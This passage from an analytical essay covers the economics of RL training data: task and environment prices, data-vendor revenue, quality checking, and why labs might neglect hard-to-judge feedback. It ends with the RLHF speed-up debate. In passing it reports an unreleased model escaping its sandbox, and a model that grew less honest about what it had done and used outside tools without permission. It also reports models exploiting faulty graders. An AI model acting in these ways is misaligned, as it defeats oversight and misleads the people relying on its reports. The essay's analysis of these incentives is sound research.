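In the discussion below *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, its author agreed that spending per task would rise, but thought the forecast was too high for the average task, perhaps by ten times or more. The post itself shows that a large budget doesn't determine spending per task, since a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each or ten million at $100 each.

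The interviews from early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, favor the skeptic. The geometric midpoint of the $200 to $2,000 range is about $630. If "a few thousand" means $3,000, the forecast was nearly five times too high for such a task. In the Chinese prices from November 2026, after the deadline, even the fully recorded work scenarios cost only about $1,500. These prices are weaker evidence about American labs, which pay higher wages and have larger computing budgets.

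The average is lower still if it includes tasks that labs make automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe the method used for SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks. Software takes proposed changes from public code repositories and keeps those that come with tests, which serve as the grader. A model then writes the installation instructions, and the software checks that the tests fail before the change and pass after it. Of 450,000 proposed changes, 21,336 became tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub, which would have cost over $15 million at $630 each. If the average includes tasks like these, "ten times too high" is a plausible estimate.

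Two points support the forecast. First, the price of a task may leave out the environment. A $1,500 task that runs in the $300,000 replica of Slack costs $2,500 in total if 300 tasks share the replica. Second, the interviews don't establish whether the price of $200 to $2,000 includes exclusivity. If it is the price of a non-exclusive task, an exclusive version could cost $800 to $10,000, and the forecast would be about right for exclusive tasks. However, Kourabi and Patel found that most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, so many of the quoted prices may already include the premium.

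The forecast was right that some tasks would become worth thousands of dollars, but probably wrong about the typical task. In the 2026 discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Mechanize's own Niederman, Yang and Erdil now say that labs want many cheaper tasks for training and pay more per task for evaluations, the tests researchers use to compare versions of a model.

### Why a test is worth more than a training task

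Yang's explanation is that training algorithms learn much less from each example than people do. An algorithm needs a great many tasks, so the lab looks for cheap ones, and a bad task wastes some computing. A researcher can learn a lot from a few hundred test results but has little time, and unreliable results can misdirect a whole project by leading the researcher to choose the wrong training method.

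Erdil again explains this with the complement argument. Training on the same few tasks too often makes a model generalize poorly, so a lab uses each task only a couple of times in a typical run. It uses a trusted test far more. A lab may produce hundreds of versions of a model for every one it releases, and it needs to score them. Consecutive versions differ only slightly, so the lab has to run each test task dozens of times to tell a real improvement from chance.

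Suppose a lab tests 200 versions, each making 24 attempts at every task. At the $7.50 per attempt in Mechanize's original calculation, the computing for one test task costs $36,000, 15 times the $2,400 for a training task. A $1,000 test task is then worth buying over a $100 one if it is at least 2.5% more useful.

So the complement argument still holds, but it leads to different prices for different uses. A lab with limited access to top specialists has good reason to assign them to benchmarks first, but it doesn't necessarily spend more on benchmarks in total than on training environments. An employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by an estimated 10 or 20 to one. At 15 to one, each benchmark would have to cost 15 times as much as a training environment for total spending on the two to be equal.

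Training tasks are also becoming harder to write. Erdil says that in 2025 a vendor could often take a public code repository, give the model exact instructions and use the repository's tests as the grader. Models are now too good for such tasks to be useful. A harder task leaves the requirements open, as a manager would when asking an engineer for a new feature. Its author has to anticipate many more ways the result could be wrong.

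Mechanize's test GBA Eval shows how much can go wrong even when a task has an exact right answer. Models have 24 hours to write software that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld game console. The console is fully predictable, so a grader can compare every frame with the correct one. Niederman and colleagues report that the models' versions usually start games well but fail once someone plays, because the models rarely tested them by playing. A grader that checked only the opening screens would have missed these failures, and training on it would have rewarded bad software.

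### Why quality is hard to buy

Even if better tasks are worth the money, labs may not get them by paying more, partly because a buyer often can't see a defect at delivery. The prompt may read well and the grader may pass a correct answer, but an error in the grader can stay hidden until a model exploits it, after the lab has paid for the task and the training.

Even a well-known public test can contain many bad tasks. Huxiu reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, found substantial problems in 59.4% of them, and stopped using the test. A lab with thousands of private tasks has much less time to examine each one.

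A lab can test whether a vendor's data helps by training one model with it and another without it, a comparison called an ablation. According to Huxiu, Chinese labs now do this for each vendor and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. The same article reports that buyers often only look the data over or try it on a very small model, and that one lab may praise a batch that another finds useless. Both labs could be right, because the value of a batch depends on what the model has already learned.

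Ablations also work poorly for small orders. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported that training a Qwen model on 1,928 of its tasks raised the score on a separate 480-task test from 16.1% to 27.3%. With a single attempt at each test task, chance could easily produce a difference of five percentage points, but the 11-point gain is clear. If the gain were proportional to the number of tasks, an order of 200 would raise the score by just over one point. The lab would need many more attempts to detect that, so it would struggle to tell a careful small vendor from a careless one.

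Contractors may also secretly use models. A researcher at a newer lab asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can make sure contractors are "not just using LLMs". A contractor paid $100 an hour can have a model draft a rubric in a minute and spend the rest of the hour on something else. The lab then pays specialist prices for AI feedback, and may give it extra weight in training because it believes an expert wrote it.

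Huxiu cites Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on this stage of training, as saying that many small vendors sell almost entirely synthetic data that a person has quickly checked. Their production costs can be close to zero for records of a model using a browser or a computer.

Spot checks don't necessarily catch this. In the Chinese order for 100,000 items, the subcontractors knew that buyers usually checked only 3% to 5%, so they prepared the first 5% carefully and had scripts fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks the first items. If 95% of the items are bad, a random sample of five will include at least one bad item more than 99.9% of the time. Random checks catch obvious padding cheaply, but they don't help if the checker can't recognize a bad legal answer.

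Checking seems to limit the supply of tasks more than a shortage of experts does. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. At seven hours each, a million tasks would take about 3,500 people working full time for a year. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more.

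Part of checking a task is making sure it is neither impossible nor too easy. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the true success rate is 2.5%, a model will fail all 64 attempts about a fifth of the time, so a good task can look impossible. With 128 attempts, that risk falls to 4%, but at $7.50 per attempt the check costs $960, as much as many of the tasks. A cheaper model can do some of the testing, though it may fail at tasks that the model in training could learn.

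If no attempt succeeds, the vendor can ask another expert to solve the task without seeing the answer. Vendors also have to look for ways to cheat the grader, block them and test again, often many times. Some vendors are hiring permanent staff to get more consistent work. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu. Permanent employment should make covert use of models easier to notice and give experts time to learn from their mistakes, but the vendor has to pay them even when orders are low.

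These limits make it hard to turn a sudden saving into much more high-quality supervision. If labs raise their budgets faster than vendors can train reviewers, they may pay more for worse tasks. The problem is greatest for work without a clear answer. A second expert who tests a research-planning task may write a different plan that is just as good, and somebody still has to decide whether the grader should accept both.

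## Have labs spent more on volume or on harder supervision?

Labs have bought both more volume and more hard supervision. They train on far more automatically scored tasks than they did in 2023, and they also pay specialists much more in total. It is less clear how much of the specialists' work is feedback on things that are difficult to judge, and whether cheaper labels contributed much to the increase. The evidence comes from vendors' revenue, leaked forecasts, workers' accounts and technical reports, each covering only part of the spending.

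### What vendors earn

Mercor's growth is the best documented. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue (before paying contractors) was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. Model developers paid about 91% of the 2026 total, or roughly $560 million.

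Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $3 billion at the end of October. Mercor had reportedly told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year. In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and Foody plans to spend part of the money on more environments. Annualized revenue projects a recent month over a full year, so it exceeds actual spending when a company is growing quickly. Mercor reached an annualized $2 billion in June but had taken in $614 million over six months.

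The table adds other vendors, mainly from an August 2026 review by Contrary Research. The Handshake figure comes from The Information.

| Vendor | Around the end of 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion for the year | None since 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million for the year | $2 billion forecast for 2025 |
| Mercor | $35 million annualized | $3 billion annualized, October 2026 |
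| Handshake AI | Not yet launched | Nearly $1 billion annualized, 2026 |
| micro1 | About $10 million annualized | $500 million annualized, August 2026 |

Some of this growth came from labs that left Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company. But the combined revenue of the last three vendors in the table grew from less than $50 million to about $4.5 billion, while Surge and Scale together earned about $2.1 billion in 2024. Even if these three had taken all of Surge's and Scale's customers, spending would still have risen by more than $2 billion a year.

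Total spending is much less certain. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature from The Verge, gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. The vendor revenues available for 2024 and 2025 add up to about $4 billion, so either labs spend heavily elsewhere or the estimate is too high. By contrast, Contrary Research cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for the whole data-labeling market in 2026, which must be too low because Mercor alone now bills more.

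### OpenAI's reversed forecast

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI's internal forecasts showed the cost of training data falling from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. The starting year was probably 2024, because the forecasts begin with revenue of about $4 billion, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue as $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Spending would be expected to fall if AI labels replaced human ones and the company kept the savings.

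The forecast soon changed direction. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on data, including experts and RL environments, and about $8 billion in 2030, which is 40 times the earlier figure for the end of the decade.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if labs were right about general intelligence, their need for human data would fall as models improved. Instead, The Verge reported, labs were spending more than ever on data for increasingly specific uses. Foody says this is because RL on one kind of task improves a model only on fairly similar tasks. He sells the data, so he has an interest in saying this, but the experiments on easy and hard tasks also found only partial carry-over.

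Data is still a small part of OpenAI's costs. The company spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), so a $1 billion data bill would be about 5% of that. Contrary Research estimates a potential market of $35 billion to $70 billion by assuming that data spending equals 10–20% of computing costs, a range that comes from the chief executive of Turing, another data vendor. The $19 billion includes staff pay, so data would be a larger percentage of computing costs alone, but the top of Turing's range looks much too high for OpenAI.

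Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that good human data costs more than the marginal computing used in training. This can be true even though computing dominates a lab's budget, because marginal computing presumably leaves out most of the experiments before the final training run.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Early data vendors paid people pennies to label pictures of cats and dogs. Surge's competitors hire mostly in poorer countries, and Contrary Research puts their typical pay at $5 an hour. In August 2026, Surge's platform advertised $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

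The move to specialists began before rubrics became common in training. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, which led Mercor to expand from recruitment into training data. By August, Fortune (2024) reported that companies had hired doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, and that this was pushing up costs. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 annotators, a third of its annotation team, according to Business Insider. Most of those laid off were generalists, and xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

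Generalist work still continues, however. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that demand for older types of data keeps growing and that the old and new types are "almost complementary to each other". *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an account based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes a former tutor who plays recorded conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops talking. The work is slow and careful, but almost anyone could check it by listening again.

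Pay is also an imperfect guide to how difficult the work is to judge. A mathematician may charge $150 an hour to write a problem with a numerical answer that software can check. One has to look at what the professionals produce to tell whether labs have bought harder supervision.

### Rubrics and imaginary companies

Much of what they produce is rubrics. People in the data industry told The Verge that labs were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, with millions of criteria in total. Workers said it was not unusual to spend ten hours or more refining one rubric.

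About two-thirds of Mercor's $614 million in revenue over six months went to contractors, which would pay for 4.1 million hours of work at $100 an hour. An order for 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each would take a million hours and cost $100 million in pay, which is plausible for a large lab. An order for 500,000 would take 5 million hours, more than all of Mercor's contractors worked in those six months, so the largest reported orders probably consist of quicker rubrics or ones that a model has drafted.

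Some projects involve much more than writing criteria. Workers say Mercor organizes lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams that act out the work of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centers. Each team gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write requests that a model fails to carry out, with a rubric and an ideal answer for each. One team's name included the number 133, so there may be many of these companies.

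This is probably the best evidence that labs pay for feedback on work that is hard to judge. A recommendation about data centers has no answer key, and a judge has to read a lot of background to tell whether it is any good.

But volume matters in this kind of work too. One retail specialist, who wrote requests designed to make the model fail, at first had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. At the same hourly pay, the vendor could get 2.3 times as many tasks for the same money. She began using chatbots to keep up. Nearly every Mercor worker interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and lower pay as projects went on. Spending on expert work can therefore grow while each task gets less thought.

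Labs also favor subjects where work is easier to check. Vendors told The Verge that demand is highest in fields that are both economically valuable and verifiable. Software engineering comes first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is popular, but it has proved less suitable for RL because legal work is harder to verify. If labs mainly wanted feedback on hard-to-judge work, that difficulty would be a reason to buy more help with law.

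OpenAI has spent on realistic work with GDPval, though GDPval is a test, not training data. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks would take a person several hours. Kourabi and Patel report that the experts who helped write them averaged 14 years' experience. Huxiu describes Anthropic and OpenAI as working through professions roughly in order of economic value, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science. That order would eventually lead them to work that is hard to judge, but only because that work is valuable.

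### How many labels go into a model

Technical reports give a better idea of volume. The table lists counts that developers have published for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also includes InstructGPT for comparison and Prime Intellect's public collection of tasks.

| Date | Model or collection | Feedback or training data | Main source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | People |
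| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 1.4 million comparisons | People |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Over 10 million annotated examples | People |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Over 25 million synthetic examples | Models and automatic checks |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 800,000 demonstrations | Models and automatic checks |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 85,000 RL tasks for agents | Automatic graders |
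| July 2026 | Prime Intellect | About 365,000 RL tasks for agents | Tests and known answers |

Meta collected about 40 times as many human comparisons for Llama 2 as OpenAI had ranked prompts for InstructGPT. Volume therefore rose sharply while people still did the judging, before AI labels could have saved Meta much. Most of this feedback was on ordinary conversation. About 82% of the comparisons for the Llama 3 family covered general English, 7% covered coding, and 6% covered reasoning and tool use.

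The later numbers look smaller because they count tasks rather than comparisons, and a model can attempt each task many times. If a model attempts each of DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks 64 times, one pass produces 5.4 million scores. At 64 attempts per task, the Prime Intellect tasks would produce 23 million scores, over 16 times the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2.

Software can check most of DeepSeek's tasks. About 50,000 involve searching for information and 25,000 involve fixing code. Only 4,417 are general tasks such as planning a trip, and DeepSeek had a model build the environments and checks for these. Its method depends on finding tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, so even the general tasks add little of the harder kind of supervision.

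Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a collection the company built from 23 existing public sets, with about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 search tasks. Many of the tasks were generated automatically. The largest software set, SWE-smith, was made by inserting bugs into working programs and keeping the tests that detect them. Only 50 of the 365,000 tasks come from a set that focuses on investigation and design, where answers can be graded with rubrics as well as tests.

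Many of the original tasks were faulty. Prime Intellect checked that each task's tests passed with a known correct solution and failed without one. After checking and filtering, it kept about 34,600 of the roughly 66,000 tasks in five of the software sets. For one set it kept 6,275 of 32,079, partly because it dropped whole programming languages. These checks can't catch a test that rejects a correct fix because it differs from the original. A count of tasks therefore overstates the useful feedback, even for work that is supposed to be easy to check.

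Labs can also increase volume after buying the data. Huxiu reports that a Chinese lab may buy 100,000 items and turn them into 300,000 by changing their form. This cuts the purchase cost per training item by two-thirds, but it adds no expert judgments, and the new versions repeat any mistakes experts made in the originals.

Once a lab can cheaply produce more material like what a vendor has supplied, the vendor can't easily sell it more of the same. A vendor that has covered one branch of law, for example, has to find another. This may push labs to buy a wider variety of expert work, although the new work isn't necessarily harder to judge.

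### Applying the three measures

Absolute spending on harder supervision has almost certainly risen. If Surge and Scale have just kept their 2024 revenue, the five vendors listed earlier now take in about three times as much as they did then. Spending on hard judgments could have fallen only if their share of the total had dropped by more than two-thirds. Such a drop is very unlikely, because labs began ordering large numbers of rubrics for finance, consulting and law over the same period. Higher wages probably don't explain the increase, since Mercor's workers mostly say their pay has fallen.

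Hard judgments have probably also become a larger share of spending, though by an unknown amount. Vendors have replaced many of the generalist hours they sell with specialist hours, but software engineering is still the largest field, and much of that work is fairly easy to check. The share can also rise just because easy labels get cheaper, so a larger share is weak evidence of how labs spent any savings.

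Direct expert verdicts have surely become a tiny share of labels, since one pass through a public collection can produce 23 million automatic scores. The answer is less clear if we count tasks instead. A lab that orders 100,000 rubrics for professional work may have a substantial share of hard-to-judge tasks, even though models do all the scoring. We can't tell from the public collections, because the leading labs keep their rubrics secret.

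### Did cheaper labels cause the shift?

Savings on easy labels could have paid for only part of the increase. Surge and Scale together earned about $2.1 billion in 2024. Even if all of that was for easy labels and AI then made them free, the saving would cover less than half of the $4.5 billion that customers now spend each year with Mercor, Handshake and micro1. The real saving must be much smaller, because Surge already employed many experts and labs still buy the older kinds of data.

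The table compares this explanation with others that could produce similar growth in spending on experts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Labs moved their savings to experts | Spending on generalists falls about as much as spending on experts rises | Spending on experts rose by more than labs could have saved |
| Budgets grew with revenue | Spending on computing and all kinds of feedback rises, with little change in the mixture | Spending rose widely, but the mixture moved toward specialists |
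| Models outgrew easy tasks | Labs stop buying a kind of work once models can do it, even if its price hasn't changed | Labs ask for tasks that their models fail, and xAI cut generalists |
| New training methods made expert work more useful | Demand for rubrics and environments jumps after RL succeeds in math and coding | Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $35 million to $760 million during 2025 |
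| Labs want experts mainly for checkable tasks | Spending on experts is highest in fields with tests or known answers | Software leads, and law is harder to use |

Revenue growth alone could account for most of the increase in data spending. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5 times in 2025. If its data spending doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, as the forecasts suggest, data fell from about 14% of revenue to 8%. OpenAI could easily have afforded the increase without saving anything on labels. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Mercor's annualized revenue also roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026.

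But a larger budget doesn't explain why xAI would lay off generalists while hiring specialists. More likely, generalists could no longer teach its models much. If so, labs would have moved to specialists even without AI labels. They would also have spent more on work that is hard for a model to do, whether or not that work is hard to judge.

The timing also suggests that labs turned to expert data because of new training methods rather than a fall in label prices. AI was already producing much cheaper labels than crowd workers in 2023, but Mercor's revenue took off in 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much RL could achieve in math and coding. Chinese labs could use cheap AI labels as early as American labs could, yet according to Huxiu they turned to expert data six months to a year later. Neither comparison is conclusive, since labs need time to change their methods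 and Chinese labs had smaller budgets.

Cheaper AI feedback also contributed by making experts' work more useful. Suppose a lab has 100,000 rubrics and its model writes 16 answers for each. Scoring the 1.6 million answers would cost $80 million with lawyers at $50 per answer, but about $26,000 with GPT-6 Sol at 1.6 cents per answer. Few labs would order so many rubrics if people had to apply them. Cheap grading here raises demand for expert judgment without first freeing any money. This fits the economic model in which easy and hard feedback complement each other, though here the cheap scores and the expensive rubric are parts of the same feedback.

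Growth in vendors' revenue may also reflect work moving from labs to vendors. If a lab replaces an internal team with a vendor that does the same job, vendor revenue rises with no change in supervision. Cohere did the reverse when it stopped using Surge in 2023 and took its labeling in-house. OpenAI stopped using Surge in 2025 but kept buying from the vendors Mercor and Invisible, so the loss of one contract is weak evidence of a change in a lab's total spending.

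Company accounts are of limited help in separating spending on volume from spending on harder supervision. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for feedback. Feedback work done by a lab's own staff is especially easy to miss. According to one person who spoke to Huxiu, about 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and teams waiting for computing time can help with labeling. An outsider would see the cost of that work only as part of DeepSeek's salaries and couldn't tell whether the researchers had been checking arithmetic or research plans.

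## What might make a lab neglect feedback that is hard to judge?

A lab that can afford harder supervision and has access to experts who could provide it can still buy too little. Its managers may reward staff for results that are easy to measure, which would hurt the lab itself. The lab may also correctly expect most of the harm from unnoticed errors to fall on other people, in which case neglect could be profitable.

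### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers according to their students' scores on a test of basic skills, the teachers will probably put more effort into teaching those skills, leaving less time for creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover. Critics of such bonuses argued that a fixed salary would be better, and the paper's model gives the conditions under which they are right.

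Let $B_1$ be the value of an extra hour on the measured duty and $B_2$ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. Let $\delta$ be the time a worker takes from the unmeasured duty for each extra hour on the measured one. If the measure is exact, the best bonus per hour is

$$B_1 - \delta B_2$$

which is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on coding tasks is worth $200 to a lab and takes half an hour away from feedback on research plans. If an hour on research plans is worth $300, the best bonus for coding is $50, a quarter of what the coding is worth. At $400, the bonus should disappear. A noisy measure lowers the best bonus further, because the employer has to compensate workers for an uncertain income.

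The result is more extreme when the unmeasured duty is essential. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but may not be able to measure the care that makes the job worth anything. If the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed price, a bonus for punctuality can draw all of that effort away from care. The best contract then has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

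A lab resembles the school in some ways. A team that chooses training data can report a higher benchmark score soon after a training run, and everyone can see whether a model came out on schedule. The team has no comparable number to show that research plans have improved. If promotions and computing time go to teams with higher scores, researchers have a reason to buy tasks that raise them, even when the lab would gain more from something else.

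A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said demand for office tasks, such as updating customer records, was likely to grow quickly because "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This fits the multitask argument, but a lab with perfect incentives might also favor office tasks, because RL needs a grader and these tasks are easy to grade. The interviews don't cover how labs reward their staff, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

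A lab could have experts demonstrate some of the work that it can't grade automatically. One person told Barber and Denain that fine-tuning on demonstrations is more practical than RL when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't. If labs rarely used demonstrations even when they could afford them, poor incentives would be a more likely cause than the difficulty of grading.

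The argument also applies to vendors. A fixed price per task is a piece rate. It rewards output, so quality depends on the vendor's conscience or the lab's checks. This may partly explain why the retail specialist's time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay piece rates often also monitor quality carefully.

A similar problem occurs during training, as when the answers of the model trained on medical rubrics became more complete but less accurate. An employer can solve the problem by paying a fixed wage, but RL can't work with a fixed reward, so the developer has to measure the neglected quality better, teach it another way or stop training sooner.

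### Harm that falls on other people

Even a lab that managed its staff perfectly would compare the cost of supervision with its own benefits. Let $c$ be the cost of some harder supervision, $s$ the profit from the additional sales it brings, and $h$ the harm that it prevents. The lab pays for a share $f$ of that harm through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. It will buy the supervision if

$$s + f h > c$$

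whereas everyone taken together benefits if $s + h > c$, even before counting what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

Suppose $1 million of supervision would earn a lab $600,000 and prevent $2 million of harm. If the lab pays for 10% of the harm, its benefit is $800,000, so it won't buy the supervision, although the total benefit is $2.6 million. It would break even if it paid for 20%.

Competition can raise that threshold. If the lab would pay for its share of the harm three years later, and fears that a rival will have overtaken it by then, it may count each of those future dollars as only 50 cents. The feedback would then break even only if the lab had to pay for 40% of the harm.

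The share $f$ is probably lowest for work that is hard to judge. If a model writes a program that crashes, the customer complains to the lab. If the model recommends a poor research project that fails two years later, the customer may blame bad luck. This difficulty in judging work also limits sales, because customers who can't recognize better advice won't pay more for it.

Labs still have reason to invest in some hard-to-judge work, because some customers can tell when it is done badly. Law partners can recognize a weak argument, and large customers can compare several models over many projects. A lab also doesn't capture the full benefit of its models' checkable skills, so it may invest too little in those as well. The externality is most serious for errors that even experienced customers miss and for harm to people who aren't customers.

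Some evidence suggests that labs feel pressure to move quickly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepare for expected stock market listings.

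According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. A company that wants its rivals to accept limits has an interest in making this argument. But the pause was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says some training stopped for two weeks, certain larger RL runs waited longer, and a large run restarted on August 28.

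### Why a lab might pay for it anyway

Customers already pay for open-ended professional work, and progress on checkable tasks makes the rest of that work more valuable to improve. Suppose a consulting project is 60% checkable work, such as building spreadsheets, and 40% open-ended work, such as deciding what to recommend. If AI makes the checkable part $a$ times as fast and the open-ended part $b$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

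$$\frac{1}{0.6/a + 0.4/b}$$

| Speed of checkable work | Speed of open-ended work | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | Unchanged | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.8 times |

Once checkable work is ten times as fast, the project speeds up by only 13% if that work becomes another ten times faster, but by 77% if the open-ended work becomes twice as fast.

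If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that the gap between the two kinds of performance is growing, a lab that closes it could gain a large commercial advantage. That should attract money to harder supervision without any change in the rules. The gap also makes neglect riskier, since customers who see excellent spreadsheets may trust the recommendation that comes with them. But even with a large reward on offer, labs may not know how to close the gap. It could be growing because they neglect open-ended work or because they have tried to improve it and made little progress.

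Hidden defects can also delay a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

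Customers could easily miss these errors, because someone who receives a finished report may not know that the model skipped a step or used a service without permission. OpenAI still gave up the release, which is good evidence that a lab can have strong reasons to care about such failures. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

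The multitask argument may explain that combination. If training rewards a model for finishing a task and doesn't penalize it for failing to ask permission, the model may learn to finish without asking. OpenAI hasn't said this was the cause.

The case is weaker evidence about failures that no one tests for. OpenAI already had tests for deception and for exceeding the user's instructions, but a model that gave slightly worse strategic advice than its predecessor might have passed every test. OpenAI also abandoned the release after a summer of widely reported incidents, when releasing a badly behaved model would have been unusually damaging. Zeff calls this a rare example of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

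### Does better feedback mainly speed up AI?

Some people concerned about AI risk have a different objection to spending on supervision. If better feedback makes models more useful, research on it could lead to dangerous AI sooner, even if the researchers only meant to make models safer. The best-known dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

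Christiano argued that researchers have to try basic methods before they can study the harder problems those methods leave unsolved. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable to them, so safety researchers had brought it forward by only a short time.

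A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by around $10 billion. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient chat format, easy access and the public's surprise at how good models had already become.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement after they put numbers on the effect. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that figure. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would have come one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The midpoint of the critic's range is about five times Christiano's. Both guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF would account for only part of the delay.

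They also disagreed about Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was notorious for hostile replies. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behavior as evidence that RLHF was commercially essential. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than other models without RLHF. The example is weak evidence because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it.

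Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making models more capable. Christiano answered that developing something earlier does make a difference, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. His reply is convincing but doesn't settle whether the work did more good than harm, which depends on how much each effect matters.

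Labs now pay billions of dollars a year for training data, including RL tasks, so feedback plainly matters to their business. This supports both the critic's view that feedback is commercially important and Christiano's prediction that companies would pursue it for their own reasons. OpenAI has come to treat RL itself as a source of risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

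The speed-up objection therefore has some force against research on cheap feedback. Labs already have good reason to reduce the cost of labels for checkable work, so an outside safety researcher who helps them do it will probably add a little capability and not much else.

Harder supervision is a more difficult case. Christiano favored research on training models to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the results, but conceded that this too would make them more useful. If a model's usefulness is now limited by how well it does open-ended work, as in the consulting example, supervising that work better could speed up AI progress more than another cut in label prices would.

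Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the research lets people do. A method that helps reviewers find flaws they would have missed improves their control over the model as well as the model's performance, while one that only raises the scores of research plans may do little for control. Externalities are another reason to favor research on finding flaws, since labs are more likely to underfund it.

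Christiano was especially persuaded by the objection that the early work came too soon. Methods such as debate needed models about a hundred times larger than Christiano had expected, so researchers could have waited. The objection is much weaker now that models are strong enough for these experiments.

### What could change a lab's choice

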